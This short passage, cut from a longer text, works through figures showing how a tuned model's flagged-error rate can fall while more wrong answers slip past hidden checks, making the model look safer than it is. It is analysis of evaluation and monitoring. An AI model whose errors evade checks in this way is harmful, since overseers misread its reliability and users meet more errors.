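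A lower detection rate could also have a harmless cause, because training may have corrected the errors that were easiest to flag. The researchers should therefore count the wrong answers that pass the hidden checks. If the original model gives 100 wrong answers and the checks flag 40, then 60 get through. If the tuned model gives 50 wrong answers and the checks flag 15% of them, about 42 get through, so users are better off even though the checks have become weaker. If it gives 90 wrong answers and the checks still flag 15%, about 76 get through. The model then looks safer because fewer of its answers are flagged, but users are exposed to more errors than before.
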